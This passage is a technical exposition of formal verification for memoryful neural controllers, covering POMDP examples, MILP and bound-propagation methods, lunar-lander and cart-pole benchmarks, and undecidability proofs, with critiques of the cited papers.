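# Formal verification of learned agents with memory: why it does not yet scale to complex environments

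## Why agents need memory and what a proof about them must cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, credit such methods with a key role in establishing that safety-critical systems are correct. Their use on learned agents is more recent. A learned agent chooses its actions with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, so nobody can check it by reading it. Many such agents also need a memory because their sensors pick up only part of what matters. For example, a car that passed a cyclist two seconds ago should still allow for the cyclist once a van hides him. A proof about such an agent must cover the world, the network and the contents of its memory together, over many steps. Researchers have produced such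 proofs for small simulated control tasks and for decision models whose true state the agent cannot observe. A car in traffic or a rover on unfamiliar ground is a much larger problem, and memory adds to the difficulty of the proof.

### Two situations that look alike

An environment is partially observable when the information the agent receives does not determine the state of the world. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot on a grid that observes only the colour of its cell, which is grey, white or blue, so it cannot tell one blue cell from another. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a finite set of states, including a starting state, a finite set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a function that assigns each state an observation, which is all the agent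 sees. If every state had a different observation, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process, and an agent with a single goal could act optimally using only the current state.

This no longer holds under partial observability, as a POMDP with eight states shows. Jansen's lecture *Planning under Partial Observability* (2019) includes a diagram of it, and *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) explains it in words. The agent's goal is to reach state s7. From the start, it has a 2/3 probability of taking a branch that leads to s3 or s4 with equal probability, and a 1/3 probability of passing through a yellow state to s5. The agent can choose between "up" and "down" only in s3, s4 and s5, which are all blue. In s5, "up" leads to the goal and "down" leads to a dead end. One of s3 and s4 requires "up" and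 the other requires "down", but after a wrong choice in either state the agent can still reach the goal, only later.

Suppose the agent always chooses "up" when it observes blue. It succeeds from s5 and from whichever of s3 and s4 requires "up", each of which accounts for 1/3 of all runs. In the remaining third, it keeps choosing "up" forever and never succeeds. The probability of success is therefore 2/3.

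The agent can do better by choosing "up" with some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, and "down" otherwise. From s3 and s4 it will eventually make the right choice. From s5 it has one attempt, which succeeds with probability p, so its overall probability of success is 2/3 + p/3. This is always less than 1 but approaches 1 as p does. However, a higher p means more attempts in the state that requires "down". With p = 0.99, the agent succeeds with probability of about 0.997 but needs a hundred attempts on average in that state. If p is 1, the agent always chooses "up" and its probability of success is 2/3 again.

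With memory, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. Jansen, Carr and colleagues give a policy that chooses "up" if the previous state was yellow, and otherwise chooses "up" or "down" depending on whether the agent has seen blue an even or an odd number of times. A single bit of memory is enough, because the agent can choose "up" at the first blue observation and then alternate between "down" and "up" at later ones. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use the same kind of two-valued memory on a similar problem with five states. A controller with finitely many numbered memory values is called a finite-state controller.

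It is harder to determine how much memory a task requires in general. The agent's best next action may depend on everything it has observed and done. The agent can summarize that history as a belief, a probability distribution over states, and update this belief after each action and observation, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that computing a best policy for a POMDP is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Restricting the policy to a finite memory makes the problem decidable but may result in a worse policy.

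In practice, engineers often let training determine what an agent remembers. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu say that recurrent neural networks are the typical choice for POMDP policies, but that it is hard to verify whether a POMDP under such a policy satisfies its safety constraints. At each step, a recurrent neural network (RNN) takes the current observation and a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and returns an output and a new hidden state for the next step. The hidden state serves as memory, like the bit in the eight-state example, but it has many components, they can take a continuum of values, and nobody assigned them a meaning. An RNN is one kind of memoryful controller, which means that its action depends on past observations and actions as well as the current observation.

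### The closed loop

A controller and its environment form a closed loop because each action changes the environment and therefore the next observation. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) defines this loop for any number of agents. For a single agent, the definition reduces to three lines.

xₜ₊₁ ∈ τ(xₜ, aₜ)

oₜ = obs(xₜ)

(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = r(oₜ, hₜ)

Here xₜ is the state of the environment at step t, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, aₜ is the action, oₜ is the observation and hₜ is the hidden state. The first line is the environment model, in which τ maps the current state and action to the set of possible next states. The second line makes the observation a function of the state, so two states that produce the same observation look the same to the agent. The third line is the controller, a recurrent function r that maps an observation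 and a hidden state to an action and a new hidden state. The full description also includes a set of permitted initial states and a set of permitted initial hidden states. A run of the system is then a sequence x₀, h₀, x₁, h₁ and so on, in which each pair follows from the previous one by the three lines.

Requirements normally concern only the environment state x. A vehicle must avoid collisions, for example, whatever the values in its hidden state h, and Hosseini and colleagues write their requirements over x alone. The proof must still include h, because two runs may reach the same x with different hidden states, and the controller may then act differently. What can happen next is therefore determined by the pair (x, h), not by x alone. In the eight-state example, an agent in the blue state that requires "down" reaches the goal on its next move if its bit is "down" and stays where it is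 if the bit is "up".

A proof also needs the set of pairs (x, h) that actually occur, which separate lists of the possible values of x and h don't provide. The agent with the alternating bit is sometimes in s5, and its bit is sometimes "down", but never both at once, because the bit is always "up" when the agent first reaches a blue state, and "up" takes it out of s5 immediately. Someone who kept two separate lists would have to allow for "down" in s5, which leads to the dead end, and so could not prove that the controller never fails, even though it never does.

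For an RNN, that set lies in a large space. If four numbers describe the environment and the network has a hidden state of 32 numbers, the proof concerns regions in 36 dimensions. An engineer knows a good deal about the first four, for instance that a cart cannot leave its track, but usually knows only what the network's equations imply about the other 32.

### What the environment may do

In the first line of the loop, τ returns a set of possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Such an environment is non-deterministic. Any outcome in the set may occur, so one proves that no permitted run violates the requirement. A POMDP is stochastic because it gives each outcome a probability, so one proves instead that the probability of a violation stays below some number.

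In the eight-state example, "always up" reaches the goal with probability 2/3. If we drop the probabilities and keep only the list of possible moves, "always up" fails because one permitted run never reaches the goal. The controller with the alternating bit passes in both cases.

Which model is right depends on what the engineer knows. Badings and colleagues take the case of a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1050 kg. The mass affects how the car accelerates, but without information about which values are likelier, the engineer has no justification for assigning them probabilities and should describe the mass only by its range. By contrast, the engineer can sensibly estimate a distribution for how the car's speed varies when the same force is applied repeatedly. The two can also be mixed, as when an engineer knows only that one outcome has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and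 the sole alternative has one between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible probability of the first outcome is then 0.6, not 0.5, because the two probabilities must add up to one.

A guarantee that covers every outcome in the model is stronger than a probabilistic one, but it is often impossible to achieve. If the model allows a sensor to fail at any step, it also allows the sensor to fail at every step, and perhaps no controller can cope with that. A probabilistic guarantee can give little weight to such unlikely runs, but it depends on the probabilities being right.

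### Requirements and verdicts

A specification is the requirement to be proved, written in a formal language. Many authors use linear temporal logic, which extends the logic of "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use it to express driving rules: the vehicle's footprint always overlaps no obstacle, the vehicle's speed in a reduced-speed zone is always at most the zone's limit, and the vehicle eventually reaches its checkpoint. The first two are safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, and the third is a reachability property.

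A bounded property concerns a fixed number of steps, as in "the vehicle touches no obstacle during the next 50 steps". An unbounded property concerns runs of any length, as in "the vehicle never touches an obstacle". For a bounded property, one can unroll the recurrent network by copying it once per step, which produces a network without recurrence. Unrolling doesn't help with an unbounded property because the number of steps has no limit, and a proof for 50 steps doesn't cover step 51.

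Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a simpler problem, with one input, one output and no passage of time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives the general form: for every input x in a chosen set, some function g(x, net(x)) is at least zero. Such a proof might show that whenever the sensor reports an obstacle closer than 20 metres, the network's braking command is at least half of full force. It would not show that the car stops in time, which depends on the speed, the road and all the commands that follow. The person who poses the single-output problem also chooses the set of inputs, whereas in a closed loop the inputs at step ten result from the first nine actions and have to be worked out. With an RNN, even the single-output problem is incomplete until one specifies which hidden states to allow. If all of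 them are allowed, the property may well fail on hidden states that never arise. Restricting the proof to those that do arise requires finding them first, which means analysing the closed loop.

A verification method takes a model and a specification and returns a verdict. It is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. If a sound method passes a braking controller, no permitted run of the model ends in a collision. A method is complete if it always reaches a verdict. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the braking controller safe or shows that a collision can happen. The definitions vary slightly between papers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes in completeness the requirement that reported violations be real, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* includes it in soundness.

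Completeness takes a lot of computation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes that verifying a deep neural network is already an NP-complete problem, and every known exact method for it can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every behaviour the system can show and possibly some that it cannot. For example, if a cart can reach positions between 0 and 0.8 metres, the interval from 0 to 1 metre is an over-approximation of its reachable set, the set of all states the system can be in at a given step. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) explains that this suffices for a proof because, if the larger set does not overlap the dangerous region, the true set inside it cannot either. The method can therefore prove that the cart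 is safe from a wall at 1.2 metres. If the wall is at 0.9 metres, the cart is still safe, but the method has to return "unknown" because it cannot tell whether the overlap is real. Such a method is sound but incomplete. In a closed loop, the excess can grow over time, because it becomes part of the starting set for the next step.

Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases, so it can establish that a fault exists but not that untested cases are safe. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with three parts, each simple on its own: a planner that draws a path, a steering controller that limits the rate of turning at low speed to protect the mechanism, and a safety system that brakes when the vehicle strays from its path and comes too close to an obstacle. On a tight turn into traffic beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle, accelerating from low speed,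 could not steer sharply enough and headed for the barrier. The safety system braked, the lower speed tightened the limit on steering, and the vehicle could end up stuck at the corner. The fault appears only with a particular combination of turn, speed and parameters, which no realistic set of tests is sure to include. A proof covers that combination even if nobody thought of it, provided that the model contains all three parts.

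That proviso applies to every proof of this kind. As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress, the guarantee covers the model, not the actual system, whereas a road test uses the real car. The model and the system can differ even inside the controller. Verifiers commonly reason about a network that computes at full precision, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the difference between that network and the deployed one to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors. More often, the mismatch is in the environment model. For example, a proof for cars weighing 950 to 1050 kg does not apply to one that weighs 1100 kg with its passengers.

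## Proving a lunar lander safe for a fixed number of steps

Lunar Lander is a simulated task in which a small craft must descend onto a pad between two flags. Hosseini and colleagues used it to compare three generations of methods, from 2019, 2023 and 2025, for proving properties of recurrent controllers over a fixed number of steps. Each method translates the proof into a problem for a standard optimisation solver, and each gives an exact answer about the model if the solver finishes. In practice, the methods differ in how fast the problem grows with the number of steps.

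### The craft and the requirement

Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments, lists eight numbers that the controller observes at each step of *Lunar Lander*: two coordinates, two velocities, the angle, the angular velocity, and whether each leg touches the ground. The controller can fire the main engine, fire the left or right orientation engine, or do nothing. Hosseini and colleagues gave their controller only the coordinates, the angle and the two leg contacts. Without the velocities, a craft tipping to the left looks the same as one tipping to the right at the same angle, so the controller has to infer the direction from earlier observations. Its network has two recurrent layers of 32 units each, so its hidden state has 64 numbers.

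The requirement is that the lander's tilt at step t is less than a bound of π/30, π/20 or π/10 (6, 9 or 18 degrees). It applies only to step t, so a proof for step 10 does not show that the tilt was within the bound at step 9. It also covers only tilt, so a lander that meets it can still miss the pad or hit the ground too fast.

The environment model is also simplified. The direction of thrust depends on the sine and cosine of the craft's angle, but all three methods need a piecewise-linear model, so Hosseini and colleagues approximated the curves with straight pieces. They note that such an approximation can be arbitrarily precise, but they don't report the error of the one they used. For a proof to apply to the simulator, the model would have to account for this error, for example by letting the next state lie anywhere in a narrow band around the pieces. Hosseini and colleagues name wind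 as the source of non-determinism. The simulator's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, also varies the thrust slightly at random whenever an engine fires, so a model that varied only the wind would leave out some of the simulator's runs.

### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

The optimisation program solves mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which consist of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The network's units compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which is linear on either side of zero but bends there. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four linear inequalities and an extra variable δ, which is either 0 or 1, describe y = ReLU(x) exactly.

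y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the last line becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then rules out negative x. If δ is 0, the third line gives y ≤ 0, so y is 0, and y ≥ x rules out positive x. This is the "big-M" encoding, named after the large constants in it, here l and u. Hosseini and colleagues cite it too, although they write the condition as y = δx, which is not linear because it multiplies two variables.

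To verify a requirement, one writes constraints that every run of t steps satisfies and adds the negation of the requirement, such as a tilt of at least 6 degrees at step t. The solver then searches for a solution, which would be a run that violates the requirement. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the requirement holds.

The δ variables make verification computationally demanding. Each ReLU can be in one of two cases, so k ReLUs have 2ᵏ combinations. The lander's controller has 64 recurrent units, which makes 640 ReLUs over ten steps. These have 2⁶⁴⁰ combinations, a 193-digit number, and the pieces of the environment model add more.

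A solver avoids trying the combinations of δ values one by one. It first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. In this relaxed version, y can lie anywhere in the triangle between the bent line of the ReLU and the straight line that joins its ends at x = l and x = u. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the solver can discard all the combinations at once. Otherwise it picks one δ, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and repeats this for both cases. In the worst case it still has to go through exponentially many combinations. Tighter bounds l and u make the triangles smaller, and the size of the triangles largely determines how soon the solver can discard a case.

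### Copying the network for every step

In 2019 several verifiers existed for feed-forward networks, which have no memory. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, made them usable for recurrent ones by unrolling. A recurrent layer computes its new hidden state as

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + V oₜ),

where oₜ is the observation and W and V are matrices of weights. Unrolled for three steps, the network takes o₁, o₂ and o₃ as its input and computes the same output as the original.

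A feed-forward network receives its whole input at the first layer, so later observations must pass unchanged through the earlier copies. Akintunde and colleagues tried two methods. The first multiplies every observation by V at the start and carries the products forward. The second carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one at the copy that uses it. Their test network observed two numbers and had 16 hidden units, so the first method carried 16 numbers per pending observation and the second carried two.

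The closed loop adds more computation, because the verifier needs an action at every step. The 2019 procedure adds a new unrolled network for each action, with one copy of the recurrent layer for the first action, two for the second, and so on. Ten actions require 55 copies, although the real network updates its memory only ten times. Copies that represent the same update always compute the same values, but each adds its own variables and constraints.

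Akintunde and colleagues tested both constructions on a pendulum that a controller should keep upright by pushing it one way or the other. The MILP had 273 variables for a single step. For eight steps, it had 4,970 variables with raw observations and 11,130 with products, while linear growth would have given 2,184. Carrying raw observations was faster in every test of four or more steps. At eight steps, it took about 0.7 seconds, while carrying products took 240 to 693 seconds.

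The method also found a real fault. The pendulum was required to lean no more than a given angle to the left after n steps. For three steps and a limit of π/70, about 0.045 radians, the tool returned a run that breaks this requirement. The pendulum starts perfectly upright, the controller pushes it left three times without correcting the lean, and it ends up at 0.046 radians, still moving left. After such a result, an engineer can retrain the controller and verify it again.

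### One copy per step

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removed the repeated copies. At step t, the MILP already contains variables for the hidden state hₜ₋₁ and the constraints that define it, so the verifier adds only one copy of the network, which takes those variables as input and defines hₜ. The procedure builds the constraints recursively. For step t, it builds those for step t − 1, adds variables for the new environment state and hidden state, and links them to the old ones through the equations of the loop. It also handles networks with several recurrent layers.

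The MILP now grows linearly with the number of steps. The 2025 paper shows that if describing the system takes m variables of some type, the problem for step t has at most (t + 1)m of them. It also concludes that a MILP solver can in principle decide every bounded requirement, because each is a finite combination of conditions on individual steps. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, and proofs rely on inductive invariants.

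Each further step of the lander adds another 64 ReLUs, which multiplies the number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs by 2⁶⁴. The encoding removes unnecessary variables, but the search is still exponential, so linear growth in the variables does not make the running time linear. Hosseini and Lomuscio reported no experiments in their three-page abstract, so the evidence for the method's speed comes from the 2025 comparison.

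### How memory enlarges an interval

Hosseini and colleagues added bound propagation through time, a method that involves no search. It keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the environment state and the hidden state, and uses these to compute the bounds for each next step until step t. Because the bounds over-approximate the possible values, the method either proves the requirement or returns "unknown".

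The algorithm as printed checks only two corners of the final box, where all numbers are at their lower bounds or all are at their upper bounds. This is enough for a requirement on a single number, such as the tilt, but it can miss violations when a requirement combines several numbers. For example, if a and b both range from 0 to 1, the two corners satisfy a − b ≤ 0.5, but a = 1 and b = 0 violates it. A sound check has to use the worst corner for the requirement.

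A small network from the 2025 paper shows where the excess comes from. It has two inputs and one memory value z, which is also its output.

y₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

The memory starts at 0, and at each step x₁ and x₂ can take any values between 0 and 1. The requirement is that z is at most 2.

Since −x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 1, y₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does y₂. Then y₁ − y₂ lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 1 − 0 = 1, so z₁ lies between 0 and 1. At the next step the sum inside the ReLU is at most 1 + 1, so z₂ lies between 0 and 2. At step 3 the upper bound is 3. The method can therefore prove the requirement for step 2 but returns "unknown" for step 3.

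The value of z is always 0 because y₁ − y₂ is never positive, so the memory has nothing to add up. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁. If x₂ is smaller than x₁, then y₁ is 0 and y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂).

The interval for y₁ − y₂ is too wide because it is computed as if y₁ and y₂ were independent. Its upper bound of 1 requires y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, but no single pair of inputs produces both values. For y₁ to equal 1, x₁ must be 0 and x₂ must be 1, and then y₂ is also 1.

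Without memory, this error would stay the same size, because a network that computed ReLU(y₁ − y₂) afresh each time would have an upper bound of 1 at every step. Memory carries the old error forward and adds the new one to it. How fast the total grows depends on the weight on the previous memory. If the third line contained w·zₜ₋₁ instead of zₜ₋₁, each upper bound would be 1 plus w times the one before. The true value is always 0, but the bound would never exceed 2 with w = 1/2, would equal the number of steps with w = 1, and would reach 1,023 at step 10 with w = 2.

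When the memory has several components, the intervals can widen even though the network is forgetting. Suppose there are two memory cells, p and q, and ignore the ReLU. At each step, the new p is 0.6p − 0.6q and the new q is 0.6p + 0.6q, which moves the point (p, q) about 15% closer to zero. But if p and q each lie in an interval of width 1, each new interval has width 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. After ten steps, the intervals are about six times their original width, while the point's actual distance from zero has shrunk to about a fifth. The lander's memory has 64 such cells. Errors also carry forward through the environment state, because wider bounds on the hidden state can make two actions both look possible, and the method must then allow for the effects of both on the craft.

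The 2025 method can also use linear bound propagation, which slows the growth of this error. It bounds each unit by a linear function of the inputs, so it keeps part of the connection between y₁ and y₂. The straight line above the first ReLU gives y₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Subtracting y₂ = x₁ + x₂ gives y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1/2 − 3x₁/2 − x₂/2, which is never more than 1/2. The bound on z still rises, but by 1/2 at each step instead of 1, and the proof reaches step 4.

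### Using the bounds to shorten the search

A MILP has no such error, because its constraints for y₁ and y₂ refer to the same variables x₁ and x₂. A solver that maximizes z₃ returns 0. But the three steps contain nine ReLUs, each either active or inactive, so the solver has to search up to 512 combinations.

Adaptive splitting uses the quickly computed bounds to make the exact search smaller. In the example, the interval for x₁ + x₂ starts at 0, so the second ReLU never has a negative input and y₂ equals x₁ + x₂. Its δ variable can therefore be deleted, which leaves two ReLUs to split per step, or 64 combinations over three steps. If the bounds show instead that a ReLU's input is never positive, its output is 0. Where the bounds don't determine the sign of the input, tightening them still helps, because it shrinks the triangle in the solver's relaxed problem.

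The 2025 implementation first runs only bound propagation, which is an over-approximation. If the result is "unknown", it builds the recursive MILP, simplifies it by adaptive splitting and passes it to the solver. The over-approximation speeds up the method, which remains exact.

### Results on the lander

Hosseini and colleagues ran all three generations on a 16-core workstation and stopped any run that reached 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. The ranges below cover the three tilt bounds.

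| Step | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | With bound propagation and adaptive splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–14.5 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 6 | over 10,000 s | 93–114 s | 72–80 s |
| 8 | over 10,000 s | 336–394 s | 193–287 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Most of the improvement at step 5 comes from the 2023 encoding, which was about a hundred times faster than unrolling. The 2025 paper doesn't specify which of the two unrolling constructions it used, and the size of that gap may depend on the choice. On the pendulum, the choice changed the time at eight steps by a factor of more than 300.

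Bound propagation and adaptive splitting made the recursive MILP about 1.5 times faster at step 5 and between 3.5 and 4 times faster at step 10. This ratio measures the effect of the two additions, because the paper's version of the 2023 method is the same program without them. The paper describes the gain at larger numbers of steps as around an order of magnitude, but its figures do not support this. The speedup exceeds a factor of ten only at steps 1 and 2 and for one tilt bound at step 3, where bound propagation alone was enough to decide the result. However, the speedup increased over the last few steps and might reach a factor of ten in longer runs.

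The paper does not explain a puzzling result at step 3. Bound propagation alone proved the 6-degree bound in 0.2 seconds, while the 9- and 18-degree bounds needed the MILP and took about 14 seconds each. A craft that tilts by less than 6 degrees also tilts by less than 9 or 18, so the quick proof should have been enough for all three bounds.

Proving that the tilt stays within a bound at every step up to the tenth requires a positive answer for each of the ten steps. The newest method's times for these steps add up to between 18 and 26 minutes per tilt bound.

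Ten steps last only 0.2 simulated seconds, because the simulator runs at 50 frames per second and advances the physics by one frame per action, according to *lunar_lander.py*. That file belongs to Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, but Gymnasium's conversion factor for angular velocity is consistent with the same frame rate. Gymnasium ends an episode after at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, so ten steps are 1% of the maximum length. The craft starts level in the simulator, so it would have to turn at an average of 30 degrees per second to reach even the tightest bound within 0.2 seconds. The paper's description of the experiment does not give the set of starting states, which affects how demanding the requirement is.

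Between steps 7 and 10, the newest method's time grew by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 1.8 per step. At that rate, it would pass the 10,000-second limit at around step 16, and a proof about step 50, one second into the flight, would take a thousand years or more. This projection is uncertain because it rests on only three steps of growth, and a faster computer or a better solver would change it. But if the time kept growing at this rate, a computer ten times as fast would reach only four or five more steps within the same limit.

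### Several agents at once

Hosseini and colleagues also applied their method to groups of agents. In the Simple Spread task, agents move on a plane with as many landmarks as agents, and should cover all the landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and moves in one of four directions or stays still. Each has its own network with two recurrent layers of 8 units. Four agents have 64 hidden numbers between them, as many as the lander, but 5⁴ = 625 joint actions at each step, compared with the lander's four. The agents can start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2.

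The experiments covered groups of two and four agents, with two requirements on the first agent. The first requirement is that the agent keeps returning to a landmark, coming within 0.1 of one at most t steps after each of the first t steps. The second is that it gets that close within t steps and then stays that close for t more. Both requirements cover up to 2t steps, and the largest t tested was 9. Verification time grew almost exponentially with t. Bound propagation alone settled none of these cases, so all of them needed the MILP solver.

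With the formulas as printed, the reported results mean that the agent meets the requirement to reach a landmark and stay there, but fails the requirement to keep returning. This is impossible, because an agent that arrives within t steps and stays for another t also meets the condition for returning. The text describes the two requirements in the opposite order, so the formulas were probably swapped. If so, the agent keeps returning to a landmark but does not stay there. The measured growth in time is the same under either reading.

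### Cutting the state as well as the neurons

Two later papers address the same growth in other ways. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents the reachable states of a recurrent loop with hybrid zonotopes, which are shapes described by continuous and binary variables. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes CLIPPER, a search method for nonlinear systems with neural controllers. Like a MILP solver, CLIPPER can divide the problem by choosing a case for one ReLU after another. It can also split the environment states possible at an intermediate step in two along one coordinate and analyse each half separately, which gives tighter bounds for everything that depends on that coordinate.

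CLIPPER decides where to cut next by using the gradient of the current bound to estimate how much each available split would improve that bound. Extending this method to a controller with memory would probably mean cutting the hidden state as well. For the lander, this would add 64 candidate coordinates to cut at every step, and the gradient would have to identify the few that matter.

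## Proving that a pole stays balanced with no time limit

In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a freely hinged pole upright on top of it. A proof about 10 steps doesn't cover step 11, because a pole that is still within its limit at step 10 may already be falling. Hosseini and colleagues therefore tried to prove that the pole stays up however long the cart runs.

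The controller observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but, like the lander's controller, no speeds. The cart starts at the centre of its track with the pole upright. The cart must always stay within 1 unit of the centre, and the pole's angle must never exceed a limit of 4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees. The printed formula limits the lean on one side only, which is probably a slip.

In a second task, a controller must eventually swing a pendulum up to the top. The methods for a fixed number of steps can prove that it does, for example by showing that every run reaches the top within 20 steps. They cannot refute it, because a run that has not reached the top after 20 steps might do so at step 21. For the requirement that the pole always stays balanced, these methods can find a run in which the pole falls, which refutes the requirement, but no number of successful steps proves it. Proving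 "always" or refuting "eventually" requires an argument about infinitely many steps.

### Why no algorithm can decide every case

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the unbounded problem is undecidable. The appendix to the full version of their paper describes a system whose environment only returns the controller's last action as its next observation, so all the computation happens in the recurrent network. Such networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1995 construction that does this with 886 hidden units, taking one network step per machine step. The 2017 paper also shows that many basic questions about ReLU networks with memory are undecidable. Hosseini and colleagues use one of its theorems to conclude that no algorithm can always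 tell whether the first component of the action will ever exceed a given number between 0 and 1.

This difficulty arises even when the controller has no memory. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) had already proved undecidability for such controllers in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*. Their controller outputs the same constant at every step, and the environment simulates a Turing machine. Four numbers describe the machine: its internal state, the symbol it is reading, and two decimals that hold the tape to the left and right of that symbol. If the next symbols on the right are 1 and 2, the right-hand decimal is 0.12. To move right, the environment multiplies this by ten to get 1.2, takes the 1 as the next symbol to read, and keeps 0.2. If the machine has just written a 2 and the left-hand decimal is 0.1, the environment adds the two and divides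 by ten, which gives 0.21. An algorithm that could always decide whether the system eventually reaches the machine's accepting state would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The earlier theorem appears to stand, although Hosseini and colleagues object to one step of its proof. That step uses a ReLU network to find the whole part of a number, but ReLU networks compute continuous functions and the whole part jumps. The objection is correct for the full range from 0 to 3. However, the tape contains only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so the network never receives a number between 0.222… and 1 or between 1.222… and 2. A continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 in the first gap and from 1 to 2 in the second.

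The 2021 paper also shows that verifying requirements over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard when they are written in a branching-time logic, which can combine statements about all runs with statements about some run. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Verifying only safety over a fixed number of steps is coNP-complete. A violating run is easy to check once found, but every known method of ruling one out can take exponential time.

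Memory does not change these results, because one can rewrite a controller with memory as a memoryless controller. The controller outputs its new hidden state as part of its action, and the environment returns it with the next observation. This fits the model of Akintunde and colleagues as long as each action has a limited number of possible outcomes. Memory does make the problem larger, because every hidden unit adds a dimension.

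Both undecidability proofs also need numbers with unlimited digits. A computer that stores each of 32 hidden values in 32 bits has at most 2¹⁰²⁴ hidden states. If the simulator stores the environment in finitely many bits too, an exhaustive search would decide every case in principle, but nobody could finish it. Practical methods settle some cases and return "unknown" for the rest.

### Runs that return to an earlier state

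To refute the claim that every run eventually reaches a target, it is enough to find a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached it. The environment can then repeat its choices and keep the run in the same loop forever. Such a run is called a lasso because it has a stretch that leads into a loop.

In a loop, the hidden state must repeat as well as the environment state. In the eight-state example from the first section, the agent with the alternating bit may stay in the same blue state for one step, which would look like a loop if we tracked only the environment state. But the bit has changed, so the agent reaches the goal on its next move. A memoryless agent that always chooses "up" is stuck there, because it has no bit to change.

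The search described by Hosseini and colleagues starts with all initial pairs of environment state and hidden state that miss the target. At each step, it computes the possible next pairs and keeps those that still miss the target. If the current set shares a pair with an earlier one, the algorithm reports a lasso.

As printed, this test can report a lasso that does not exist. Suppose a system can start in A or B, and moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the target. The possible states are A and B at the start, and B and C one step later. Both sets contain B, so the algorithm reports that the system may never reach the target. But every run reaches it, and B appears in both sets only because different runs visit it at different steps. A correct search must require that a single run visits the same pair twice. The paper's definition of a lasso includes this requirement, and the mixed-integer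 program can express it because it has variables for every step of a run. The implementation may therefore be correct even though the printed algorithm is not.

Even a correct search misses some failures, because a run can avoid the target forever without repeating exactly. For example, a hidden value that starts at 1 and halves at every step never repeats. The search would continue to its depth limit and return "unknown".

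### Sets that no step can leave

Proving that a requirement always holds takes an inductive invariant, which is a set of pairs (x, h) that contains every starting pair and in which every step from a pair in the set ends in the set. If every pair in the set meets the requirement, every run meets it, however long. In the small network from the previous section, the memory z is always 0, so the set containing only z = 0 is an invariant, and it proves that z never exceeds 2. Interval bounds cannot find this invariant because they widen at every step.

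Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 paper contains an earlier algorithm for "always", which tests whether the set of acceptable environment states is itself an invariant. It collects all the actions the controller might take anywhere in that set, then checks that none of them leads out of the set from any state in it. The method is sound, but it ignores which action the controller takes in which state. To pass, a cart-pole controller that sometimes pushes left and sometimes right would have to remain safe even if it pushed the wrong way with the pole at its limit.

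The 2025 algorithm keeps that connection and looks for an invariant in two ways at once. The first starts from the initial pairs and computes the set of possible pairs after each step. If one of these pairs breaks the requirement, the answer is "false". If a step produces only pairs that earlier steps produced, the sets together form the smallest possible invariant, and the answer is "true".

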